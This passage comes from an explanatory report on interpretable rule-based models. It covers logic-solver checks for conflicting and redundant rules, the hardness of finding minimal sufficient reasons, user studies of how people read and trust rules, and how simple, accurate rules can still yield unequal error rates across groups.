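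The 2022 version made one exception, letting the narrow rule decide when every case that met it also met a wider one. The revised version treats all overlaps alike, partly because such nesting was rare.

In TURS, whether a rule applies depends only on its printed condition, which is an improvement over a hidden ranking. But the printed rules do not include the 43%. To calculate it, a reader needs to know how many training flights met each combination of rules. Without these counts, a person cannot reproduce every prediction by hand. The software stores the counts, so a developer could publish them.

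### Compact on most datasets, long on a few

Yang and van Leeuwen compared TURS with eight other learners on 31 public datasets. TURS had the highest AUC on 11 of them. CN2, an older method that averages the probabilities of overlapping rules, also had the highest AUC on 11, but it fell further behind on the rest. Yang and van Leeuwen measured a model's length by the total number of conditions in its rules, leaving out any learner whose AUC was more than 0.1 lower. By this measure, TURS produced the shortest model on 16 datasets. For predicting diabetes, it used about six conditions in three or four rules and had the highest AUC of any learner, 0.748. CART, a standard decision-tree learner, used about 700 conditions and had a lower AUC.

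The longest TURS model was for "avila", a dataset for identifying which of twelve copyists wrote a passage of a medieval Bible. It averaged 687 conditions in about 156 rules. No shorter model had a comparable AUC, although RIPPER was slightly more accurate with 707 conditions. Liu and Mazumder's limit for auditing by hand was about 20 rules, and TURS exceeded it on six of the 31 datasets. Each avila rule has only about four conditions, so the reason for a single prediction can be short even when the whole model is far too long for anyone to audit.

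The penalty on conflicts seems to work. On eight datasets the learned rules never overlapped, and on most of the others overlapping rules gave nearly the same probabilities, though on three they disagreed noticeably more. When Yang and van Leeuwen picked one of the applicable rules at random instead of combining them, AUC changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. This is good evidence that any applicable rule is roughly faithful to the model on average, but weaker evidence for individuals, because AUC can stay the same while some people's probabilities change a good deal.

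### What a logic solver found in common toolkits

In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) looked for conflicts and surplus text in models from widely used software. They translated each model into logic and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to make a logical formula true or proves that there is none. They also supplied background facts, for example that anyone who weighs more than 90 kg weighs more than 85 kg, so that the solver would not consider impossible people.

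The solver checks two rules with different predictions for negative overlap by searching for a possible case that meets all the conditions of both. To check whether a rule is redundant, it searches for a case that meets that rule and no other rule with the same prediction. If there is none, deleting the rule changes nothing. For instance, a rule for people with more than five priors is redundant if another rule predicts the same outcome for people with more than three.

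A single condition can be redundant in two ways. It is locally redundant if the rest of its own rule already implies it. In one of Siala and colleagues' examples, a rule requires a salary above zero and an age above 10, but the age condition is redundant because, under the background facts, only adults have salaries. A condition is globally redundant if dropping it would add only cases that other rules with the same prediction already cover. In the CORELS list from the previous section, the middle rule flags people aged 21 to 23 with "2 or 3 priors", but the next rule flags everyone with more than three, so the upper limit is redundant and "at least 2 priors" would give the same predictions.

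The table shows results for two rule learners, Orange and Boomer, and for classification trees from scikit-learn and Interpretable AI. It leaves out models that the solver could not finish within an hour.

| | Models | Average number of rules | Conflicting pairs of rules | Models with a globally redundant condition | Share of conditions redundant in those models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 115 | 175 | 50% | 13 | under 1% |
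| Boomer | 164 | 97 | 99% | 20 | under 1% |
| scikit-learn trees | 175 | 35 | none | 175 | 33% |
| Interpretable AI trees | 177 | 17 | none | 135 | 10% |

Two rules conflict if they give different predictions and some possible case would satisfy both. Trees have no conflicting pairs because exactly one path fits each case. But the same structure leads to unnecessary conditions. Every scikit-learn tree in the table had some, and on average they made up a third of the conditions. Interpretable AI's trees had fewer, probably because it searches for optimal trees.

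Boomer adds up a number from each rule that applies, so its rules are meant to overlap, and the 99% overlap figure mostly confirms that its models don't rely on one rule to give the reason. For Orange, the solver counts any conceivable case, and two rules about unrelated features can nearly always both apply to somebody, so the 50% figure does not mean that half the real cases meet conflicting rules. Checking only real cases can instead miss overlaps. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, object that IDS counts overlaps only among the cases in its dataset, so a new case can fall into an overlap that nobody knew about.

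Siala and colleagues also tested Anchors, a popular post-hoc method that explains a black box's prediction with an if-then rule meant to guarantee that prediction. They generated these rules for four kinds of black box on three datasets and found conflicting pairs in all twelve combinations, making up 0.25% to 9.4% of pairs. If two rules predict opposite outcomes and can both apply to one person, at least one of them does not guarantee its prediction.

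### The facts that settle a decision

These problems make it useful to define exactly what a true reason is. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, use a definition known as an abductive explanation, or minimal sufficient reason. Take a case v to which the model κ (kappa) gives the prediction c. A set of features X is sufficient if

for every possible case x: if x agrees with v on all the features in X, then κ(x) = c

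Once these feature values are fixed, nothing else about the person can change the prediction. The set of features is minimal if removing any one of them would make this false.

A printed rule can fail this test in both directions at once. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a rule list with six abstract features. With hospital labels added for illustration, its opening rules are:

1. If the patient is over 60 and has chest pain, admit.
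2. Otherwise, if the patient is vaccinated and has normal temperature and normal blood pressure, send home.
3. Otherwise, if the patient is 60 or under and has chest pain, admit.
4. Otherwise, if temperature and blood pressure are normal, send home.

A vaccinated 40-year-old has normal temperature and blood pressure and no chest pain. Rule 2 applies, and the hospital sends the patient home. Rule 2's printed condition is not sufficient for that decision, because under rule 1 the hospital would admit a 70-year-old who also met it but had chest pain. The vaccination requirement is also unnecessary, because the hospital would still send this patient home under rule 4 if they were unvaccinated. A minimal sufficient reason for the decision is that the patient has no chest pain, normal temperature and normal blood pressure, but rule 2 does not mention chest pain.

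Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a way to find a correct reason by hand. It starts with the conditions of the rule that applied. For each earlier rule that predicts something else, it then adds the negation of the first condition the case fails. For this patient, that adds "60 or under" to the three conditions of rule 2. The resulting reason is sufficient and none of its four facts can be removed, but the other reason has only three. In longer lists, this method often includes unnecessary facts.

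A rule can list facts that the prediction doesn't depend on, even when all the rules predict the same outcome. Rule A flags a 30-year-old with 25 priors and a high COMPAS rating, and it lists an age of at most 45 as part of the reason. But the model would flag this person at any age, because Rule B, which requires at least 20 priors, applies above 45. The minimal reason is the 25 priors and the high rating.

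### Why finding a minimal reason is hard

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding a minimal sufficient reason is NP-hard for rule lists. No method can be fast on every rule list unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect. One construction from their proofs helps show why. It turns any collection of constraints with three alternatives each, such as "Ann attends, Bob attends or Carla attends" and "Bob stays away, Carla attends or Dan attends", into a rule list. For each constraint, one rule predicts "no" if a proposed guest list breaks it, and the last rule is "otherwise, yes". The rule list therefore predicts "yes" for exactly the guest lists that meet every constraint.

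If the constraints contradict one another, every guest list gets a "no", so the minimal sufficient reason for a "no" contains no facts. If some guest list meets all the constraints, the reason for rejecting another list must contain at least one fact. A fast way to find minimal sufficient reasons would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a given set of constraints can be met. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem with no known method that is fast in every case.

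The problem is also hard for unordered rule sets, even when all the rules predict the same outcome and every other case gets the default. It is easy for a decision tree because each path is just a set of conditions, so it is enough to check that every path to a different outcome conflicts with the chosen facts. In a rule list, whether a rule decides a case also depends on every rule above it.

Finding minimal sufficient reasons is hard in the worst case, but computers handle it well in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 rule lists, five on each of 72 datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules. On an ordinary laptop, a SAT solver found every minimal sufficient reason for every case, taking at most half an hour per list. They left out learners of very short lists, including CORELS, partly because lists of a couple of rules were of no interest for their purpose. This is a point in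 favour of short models, since a patient reader can find the minimal reasons for a three-rule list without a solver.

### When a person can state the reason by hand

If all the rules predict the same outcome, anyone to whom a rule applies can quote it as a true reason, however many other rules there are. Siala and colleagues prove more generally that a rule that applies is a sufficient reason as long as no rule with a different prediction overlaps it. They also show that the reason is minimal if the model has no negative overlap and the rule has no redundant conditions. Their proof covers conditions of the form "feature equals value". If the conditions use thresholds, the rule is still a true reason, but it may be longer than necessary for some people, as it is for the 30-year-old with 25 priors.

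For people to whom no rule applies, listing one failed condition from each rule stays simple, though with 156 rules it is tedious.

In a rule list with mixed outcomes, the reason for a prediction is short near the top and gets longer further down, because it has to rule out every earlier rule with a different prediction. Finding a change to the inputs that would reverse a prediction can be harder still. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that even deciding whether such a change exists is NP-complete for rule lists, so the counterfactual explanations that defenders of black boxes recommend are not necessarily easy to find in a readable model either.

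When conflicting rules apply, a person cannot confirm the reason for a decision from the printed rules without also seeing how the rules are ranked. Even when only one rule applies, the full reason may include that higher-ranked rules did not apply, as with the flu patient who had no blood in the stool.

An agency can check which of these situations applies before it adopts a model. It can run the solver's checks, delete redundant rules and conditions, and reject a rule set in which rules with opposite predictions can apply to the same case. If it keeps a model with overlaps, it can publish the ranking or counts used to resolve them. If the model is published, a defendant who cannot find a minimal reason by hand can run a solver on it, which Rodríguez could not have done with COMPAS.

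## Do people understand rule sets and catch their mistakes?

A published rule set helps a judge or a defendant only if they can understand it, and they may understand it in some ways but not others. Suppose a judge has the file of a 46-year-old with nineteen priors and a high COMPAS rating, whom Rules A and B do not flag. The judge might apply both rules correctly and predict the model's output, "no reoffending", but fail to notice that it is probably a mistake. The judge could also trust or distrust the model for unrelated reasons, such as a colleague's opinion of it.

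Researchers have studied how well people follow rules, predict a model's output and notice its errors, and how much they trust it. Most participants were students and paid online workers. Results on one of these measures are a poor guide to results on the others.

### Following rules and predicting the model

How well people understand a model depends partly on its format. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues asked inexperienced users to solve problems with decision trees, written rules and decision tables, which are grids that show an outcome for each combination of conditions. The users were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables. They did worse with larger models, and Huysmans and colleagues concluded that models beyond a certain size are of little practical use. In *On Cognitive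 Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim point out that the effect of size was weaker in parts of the study, and that the users may have struggled because they did not know the subject of the data.

"Interpretable Decision Sets" (2016) reports a study of 47 Stanford students from a data-mining course, who already knew how "and", "or" and "if-then-else" work. Each student saw either a rule set from IDS, the paper's method, or a rule list from another learner. Both models had about a dozen rules for diagnosing diseases such as asthma, depression and lung cancer. The students described in their own words which patients the model would diagnose with a given disease, and answered true-or-false questions about whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be sure of the diagnosis.

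| | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

A common mistake with the list was forgetting that a rule applies only when the rules above it do not. Students with the rule set sometimes described only one rule when several led to the same disease, or left out a condition.

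The comparison is not quite a fair test of format, because two different learners produced the models and the list had no rule for two rare blood cancers. The students also had to explain the printed rules, but IDS resolves conflicts between rules with a ranking that it does not print. Someone could therefore describe every rule correctly and still wrongly predict the software's output for a patient who meets two conflicting rules.

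In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to study what makes some rule sets harder to read than others. The rule sets described which foods imaginary aliens liked or which medicines suited their symptoms, so nobody could use outside knowledge. In the medical version, people chose a medicine that the rules would recommend, checked whether a suggested medicine fitted the rules, and judged whether changing one symptom would alter that result.

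People took about one second longer for each extra line in the rule set and about six seconds longer for each extra concept that combined several conditions. They were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when such a concept was named and defined separately than when its conditions were written out inside the rule. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. Repeating the same feature in several rules made little difference, which suggests that reducing overlap does not save readers much time, though designers may have other reasons for doing it.

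None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed. The type of question had a larger effect. In the experiments on model size, people's odds of a right answer were four to six times lower when they judged the effect of a changed symptom than when they predicted the model's output. Contesting a decision usually involves the harder kind of question. Glenn Rodríguez, for example, wanted to know whether correcting one input would have changed his score. Lage and colleagues also compare judging the effect of a change to checking whether a person of another race or gender would have received the same prediction.

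### Noticing a wrong prediction

People can't tell when a rule about aliens is wrong, because they know nothing about aliens. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a more familiar subject, the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York. The model was a linear regression, not a rule set, but people could read it and calculate its predictions by hand. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed base figure. A second version used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway.

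In the first experiment, 1,250 online workers saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with or without its weights, or no model at all. Everyone saw the same facts about each flat, and for ordinary flats both models predicted the same price. Participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated what the flat had sold for. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing their model's prediction, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. On ordinary flats, people would have come closer to the real price by copying the model than by adjusting its figure.

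Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then showed all participants an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added more than a million dollars for the bathrooms alone. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. On a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people given any version of the model estimated the price less accurately than people given no model.

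A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth to match typical American ones, gave much the same results. The group that saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices, which suggests that a long readable model can be harder to use than a short one or a black box.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there would be a model. This time, seeing the model's weights did not make them worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people in the earlier experiments from the flat's odd layout. They tested this on another 800 people, telling about half of them that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the price less than those who saw a black box, but the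 two groups did about equally well when they got the message.

The message worked because the experimenters already knew which flats were unusual. In a real office, software would have to pick out such cases, for instance by comparing each new case with the training data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this, and also hiding the model's details until the user asks for them, but they had not tested either idea as a working system.

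Readable models were more useful when someone examined the whole model in advance. The experimenters had found their trick flats by reading the model's weights, which showed that it would overprice extra bathrooms, and they remark that this would have been harder with a black box. Lage and colleagues describe a medical example from 2015, in which a model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The researchers who inspected it realised that doctors had treated these patients more aggressively, which had lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care could have sent high-risk patients home. These cases show that careful readers can find serious faults, but they don't show how many faults such readers miss.

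### Saying you trust a model and acting on it

Researchers measure trust by asking people how confident they are in a model or by observing how closely they follow it, and the two measures can give different results. In the first experiment on flats, people rated their confidence in each prediction on a five-point scale. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were about a quarter of a point more confident than those who saw the eight-feature black box, but their own estimates were just as far from the model's predictions. The difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment.

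The third experiment used a more direct measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is a person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction m, and u₂ is their estimate afterwards. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and moves to $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the readable two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, and it did not change noticeably when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues labelled the black box "Human Expert".

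More trust is desirable only if the model deserves it. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much, while short or missing explanations had the opposite effects. *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes an experiment in which misleading explanations of a black box changed how much domain experts trusted it. An honest rule set prevents this deception because it has no separate explanation to falsify, but readers can still find a true rule unconvincing or a bad one persuasive.

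### Which rules people find plausible

Most rule-learning algorithms penalise long rules, partly because their designers assume that people prefer short ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested that assumption by collecting 2,958 judgments from 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. In their main experiment, people saw a longer and a shorter learned rule and said which was more plausible. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, the quality of life in cities, deaths in road accidents and film ratings. The two rules in a pair usually covered a similar number of cases with similar accuracy, so they differed mainly in length.

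Fürnkranz and colleagues found that people did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects they tested. They measured the link between a rule's length and its plausibility with Kendall's τ, which is 0 if there is no link and 1 if people always rank longer rules as more plausible. It was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for cities, and close to zero for road deaths and films.

Two rules from their mushroom data show why a longer rule may appeal. The short one calls a mushroom poisonous if it smells foul. The long one calls it poisonous if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The short rule covers 2,160 mushrooms and the long one 2,192, all of them poisonous. The long rule reads more like a description of a kind of mushroom, but the short one is quicker to check.

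Some of the preference for longer rules came from misreading "and". In ordinary English, "He invited friends and colleagues" does not mean every guest was both a friend and a colleague. Someone who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition widens it. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore gave new participants an entry quiz with some rules that could not apply to anything because their conditions contradicted each other. The share who failed the quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms.

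A related mistake is the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student with strong views on social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. In 1983 they reported that 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Similarly, adding a condition to a rule can't make it cover more cases. But the added condition may make the rule right more often about the cases it covers, so choosing the longer rule is not always a fallacy.

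People also paid little attention to how much evidence a rule had. In another experiment with the film data, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule predicted a bad rating for every English-language film and was right for 518 out of 995, or 52%. A longer rule added the condition that the film came out in 2010 and was right for 29 out of 55, or 53%. A percentage based on 55 films can easily be off by seven points, so the one-point difference is no evidence that the longer rule is more accurate. Across the pairs of rules, people favoured those with higher percentages, and the number of films had no detectable effect.

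Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, list twenty biases that might distort how people read learned rules, and ways to counter them. Their evidence comes mainly from psychology, and they say researchers still need to test the effects on machine-learning rules. The quiz on "and" is one such test, and its results suggest that a bank or court should check that its staff understand the word before using a rule set. Deleting redundant conditions, as the previous section recommended, makes rules quicker to read but might make some of them less convincing.

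### Perceived fairness

Whether people feel a decision was fair is a different question from whether a model satisfies statistical parity or equalised odds. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) separates people's views on whether they received enough information, whether the process was fair and whether the decision was appropriate overall. It describes an experiment that compared five styles of written explanation, including one based on audit results. Explanations generally helped people understand the decision, but their view of its fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable.

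Perceived fairness can rise with measured fairness. Rasel and colleagues also cite a study of simulated job shortlists in which people rated the process as fairer when the researchers made the algorithm fairer. But a defendant normally sees one decision, not the error rates for each group. The CORELS list doesn't mention race and is easy to follow, so many defendants might find it fair, especially those it does not flag, even though its error rates differ between Black and white defendants. A model with equal error rates could seem unfair to everyone it flags. An agency therefore needs to survey people about whether the model seems fair and measure its error rates for each group.

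### From online workers to professionals

The online experiments leave out many of the people who would find rules hardest. Lage and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two rounds of practice questions, and 367 of their 900 recruits remained in the analysis. They designed the tasks with expert users in mind but say that nobody yet knows how well such results apply to experts. The results probably overstate how well an ordinary defendant would understand rules. A trained official who has used the same rules for months might do better than the participants.

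Experts' knowledge also affects which models they prefer. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was familiar and smaller ones easier when it was not. In research from 1993, doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a display that showed how every feature counted for or against the diagnosis. Learning algorithms that aim only for brevity may therefore produce rules that professionals do not accept, even if laypeople read them quickly.

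Recent work with clinicians mostly records opinions. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, compared the usefulness of different explanations for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from written notes. The explanations included highlighted words, similar past patients and short rationales by a language model, but not rule sets. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), an expert group looked at predictions of heart attacks. The clinicians in the group were more interested in overall performance and regulatory approval than in technical detail, although they did want to know which features the model used. Both clinicians and regulators thought that a confidence score of 97% on a correctly classified patient would reassure doctors, but the score was just as high in the other case they examined.

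A hospital cannot tell from these preferences whether its doctors would catch a bad rule. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) proposes adding more abstract summaries to learned rules with numeric conditions, out of concern that doctors and patients may not fully understand the rules. Researchers would need to test separately whether such summaries help people notice errors, since the flats experiments showed that information meant to help people can also distract them.

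The flats experiments are only indirect evidence about courts and hospitals. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that results might differ for rule lists, for medical or judicial decisions and for experts. A doctor would know much more about an odd case than an online worker knows about property. But noticing that three bathrooms are strange in a one-bedroom flat took attention rather than special knowledge, and a judge with a long list of hearings may not have much more attention to spare. Asking officials to write down their own judgment before they see the model's prediction takes little effort, and an agency could test this precaution on old cases with known mistakes before it puts a rule set into use.

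## Why can an accurate, simple and readable rule set be unfair?

A rule may apply the same condition to everyone, fit on one line and predict fairly well, yet make one kind of mistake far more often about one group than about another. An official who checks every file carefully can still miss this, because the difference only appears when someone compares results across many people.

### Two rules with one condition each

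Suppose a county has records of 2,000 defendants, half in group A and half in group B. Within two years, 500 people in A and 300 in B reoffended. A learner has to choose between two rules. The priors rule flags anyone with three or more priors, and the missed-court rule flags anyone who has ever missed a court date. The figures are invented:

| | Priors rule, A | Priors rule, B | Missed-court rule, A | Missed-court rule, B |
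|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 of 500 | 120 of 300 | 300 of 500 | 170 of 300 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 of 500 | 70 of 700 | 130 of 500 | 120 of 700 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 60% | 40% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% | 26% | 17% |

The priors rule misclassifies 300 people in A and 250 in B, so it is right in 72.5% of cases. The missed-court rule misclassifies 330 and 250, so it is right in 71%. The learner adds a penalty of λ per rule to the error, but each option has one rule, so the penalty is the same for both and the learner chooses the priors rule. This choice avoids 30 errors among 2,000 people, but the priors rule misses reoffenders in B twice as often as in A and wrongly flags non-reoffenders in A three times as often as in B.

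The priors rule is correct for 70% of group A and 75% of group B, so checking accuracy separately for each group would give little cause for concern. But the kinds of mistakes differ, with wrongful flags making up half of the rule's mistakes about A and 28% of its mistakes about B.

The missed-court rule is not better for everyone. Each rule misses 330 reoffenders in total, but the missed-court rule wrongly flags 250 people instead of 220, with 20 fewer in A and 50 more in B. A law-abiding person in B therefore has good reason to prefer the priors rule. Choosing a rule means deciding who should bear the mistakes, and a learner that minimises error plus a penalty for length settles this without anyone having discussed it.

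Another measure even favours the priors rule. Of the people it flags, 70% in A and 63% in B reoffend, while for the missed-court rule the figures are 70% and 59%. These measures are tied together by arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that reoffends and v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

For the priors rule in group A, this gives 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.3, as in the table. If two groups have different values of p but the same v and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a rule that never flags anyone wrongly. In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) therefore advise institutions to state openly which kind of fairness they have chosen and what they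 gave up for it.

### What an auditor can find by reading

An auditor who has only the printed rules can start by looking for protected attributes. They are easy to spot in the CORELS list, which uses age and sex, and nearly as easy to spot in a points score from *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025), which predicts whether credit card customers in Taiwan will default. A late payment in each of two particular months adds 5 points, being female adds 2, and the model predicts default when the total is above 10. The auditor can work out from these rules alone that a man who was late in both months and has no other points gets 10, so the model predicts that he will pay, while a woman with the same record gets 12, so the model predicts that she will default.

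The finding could matter in court. Chhun and colleagues note that in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against basing insurance prices on sex, even where the statistics support a difference.

The auditor's next task is to look for conditions that might be proxies. Postcodes are an obvious candidate because they often go with income and ethnic origin. Jung and colleagues dropped unstable housing and type of lawyer from their bail checklist for this reason. But this check depends on the reader already knowing about the connection, and a condition such as "three or more priors" looks normal in a criminal court. In the example, that condition carries a good deal of information about group membership, which the reader couldn't learn from the wording of the rules. Group A makes up half of all defendants but 72% of those with three or more priors (500 of 690), compared with 60% of those who have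 missed court.

Many lenders have relied on leaving out protected attributes, an approach called fairness through unawareness. Chhun and colleagues consider it largely obsolete, because AI models with many inputs can infer these attributes from income, type of employment contract, banking history and area. A rule set with three or four conditions has much less scope for this than a neural network, but the priors rule produces a gap of 30 points with only one condition.

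*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) uses 20,000 applications to a real digital lender in southern Europe. Its readable model, a logistic regression, left out all sensitive attributes but still had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67, meaning that the disadvantaged group received favourable decisions at about two-thirds the rate of everyone else. The "80 percent rule", an American hiring guideline, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. A neural network trained on the same applications predicted defaults better, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but its disparate-impact ratio was lower, at 0.58.

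Readability did not prevent the disparity, which was worse in the black box. The order of the two models is probably more reliable than the exact ratios, which depend on the cut-off for approval. Alcarva also reports that the logistic regression's probabilities had a Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.162. Giving every applicant the average default risk of 15.2% would score about 0.129, if the test cases had the same default rate as the whole set. Giving some training cases more weight than others raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 1.1 points, but the lender first had to measure the disparity.

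### What an auditor needs data for

To measure the gaps between groups under the priors rule, an auditor needs a sample of past cases with each person's features, outcome and group. The auditor applies the rule to every case, counts the four combinations of prediction and outcome in each group, and calculates the rates in the table above. ProPublica did the same for COMPAS without access to its formula, so being readable gives a rule no advantage at this stage.

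The auditor then has to allow for chance. The gap in false positive rates is 30% − 10% = 20 points, and its standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7/500 + 0.1 × 0.9/700) ≈ 0.023

This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 25 points. With a tenth as many cases, the interval would run from about 5 to 35 points, and the auditor would know that a gap existed but little about its size. Small samples are a particular problem when checking combinations of attributes. A rule may treat women fairly on average and group A fairly on average, yet treat women in group A badly. Separate checks on sex and group may not reveal this.

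In Europe, an auditor may also have trouble getting the data. Chhun and colleagues note that the GDPR prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion or health except in limited cases, while sex and age count as ordinary personal data. A bank can therefore easily compare its error rates for men and women, but needs an exception to compare ethnic groups. Meanwhile, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including those assessing creditworthiness, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

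Even a complete table of error rates may mislead if the recorded outcomes are biased. Suppose that 500 people in B really reoffended, as in A, but that police arrested only 300 of them. If the other 200 resemble B's recorded non-reoffenders, 10% of them, or 20 people, have three or more priors. The priors rule then misses 360 of B's 500 reoffenders, or 72%, although the miss rate in the county's records is 60%. The auditor could discover this only from information outside the records, such as surveys of crime victims.

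Missing features cause a similar problem. A reader can see which features a rule uses, but not which ones nobody recorded. Many reoffenders in B might have convictions in another state that the county's files leave out. They would appear to have no priors, and the priors rule would miss them. The auditor would see the gap in the error rates, but would have to look into how staff compiled the records to find its cause.

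An audit ends with a judgement about what the gaps mean. Chhun and colleagues distinguish a disparity, a measured difference between groups, from discrimination, which depends on context and on whether the difference is justified. Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that we can learn little about what happens to people from an algorithm's statistical properties unless we also study the organisation that uses it. A county might jail the people the priors rule flags, or it might text them before each hearing. The false positive rates would be 30% and 10% either way, but only in the first case would wrongly flagged people lose their freedom.

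### Looking at the alternatives

An auditor with data can also check whether the learner passed over a fairer rule set that was nearly as accurate, as it did with the missed-court rule. Ciaperoni and colleagues developed a way to list the whole Rashomon set of rule sets. Like CORELS, it skips any group of models whose scores must all be too high. When all rules predict the positive outcome, adding a rule can only flag more people, so the number of false positives never falls. For any rule set S, the quantity

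b(S) = share of cases that are false positives + λ|S|

is therefore a minimum for the score of S and of every larger set that contains it. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the ceiling θ is 0.4. A single rule whose false positives make up 25% of all cases has a b of 0.35, and any larger set containing it has to score at least 0.45. With 30 candidate rules on the COMPAS data, the algorithm found all 21 rule sets below the ceiling in about a hundredth of a second. A version without this shortcut had not finished after 12 hours.

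When the Rashomon set is too large to list, a second algorithm divides all possible rule sets at random into many small cells, counts the good ones in one cell and multiplies that count by the number of cells to estimate the total. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate.

In one Rashomon set that Ciaperoni and colleagues computed from the COMPAS data, accuracy ranged from 56% to 65%, while statistical parity by race and by gender varied widely. A model with 56% accuracy may have a small parity gap simply because it flags very few people, since the empty rule set, which flags no one, satisfies parity perfectly and is about 55% accurate. But Ciaperoni and colleagues also picked out two rule sets with similar accuracy and very different parity gaps by race. A court that chose between them on accuracy would have had almost no reason to prefer either.

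Ciaperoni and colleagues also examined the 1,409 rule sets of another Rashomon set, comparing men and women on four measures of fairness. A random tenth of the set was enough to estimate the median and largest gaps well. The smallest gap was harder to estimate, though it is the one an auditor needs when looking for a fairer alternative. To pick a model, they kept the fairest quarter of the rule sets on a chosen measure, then took the one with the best score.

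Langlade and colleagues used an optimisation program to find, without listing models, the smallest and largest parity gaps possible for any model within set limits on error and size. Their models were points scores, with size measured by the number of non-zero weights. On the COMPAS data, with at most five non-zero weights, every score within their loosest error limit flagged African-American defendants more often than others, by at least 18.7 percentage points on average. That error limit was a fifth of the way from the best score's error to the error of always predicting the more common outcome.

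Limiting scores to fewer weights left fewer ways to make them fair. In the Taiwanese credit card data, with the error limit halved, scores with up to 15 weights ranged from predicting default 21.5 percentage points more often for women to predicting it 12 points more often for men. With at most nine weights, they ranged from 12.4 to 0.9 points more often for women. Langlade and colleagues conclude that discrimination against women, in the sense of unequal flagging rates, is inevitable with so few weights. This conclusion is too strong, because 0.9 is an average over five samples of 500 people each, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. In some samples, a nine-weight score could probably have flagged men more often.

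This kind of search could matter in American employment law, where a company may defend unequal results as a business necessity if no alternative would serve its purpose with less discriminatory effect. An opponent could use the search to find such an alternative, but the company could answer that no fairer model with nine weights exists, even though one with fifteen does. Langlade and colleagues suggest that if the law required very short models, the resulting imbalance might count as a business necessity. A court should at least ask why the company needed to limit its model to nine weights.

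*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) finds that developers can get a much fairer model by deliberately searching among equally accurate ones. Finding the fairest one is NP-hard in general, but the paper gives conditions under which it is easy.

### Whether simplification itself creates inequity

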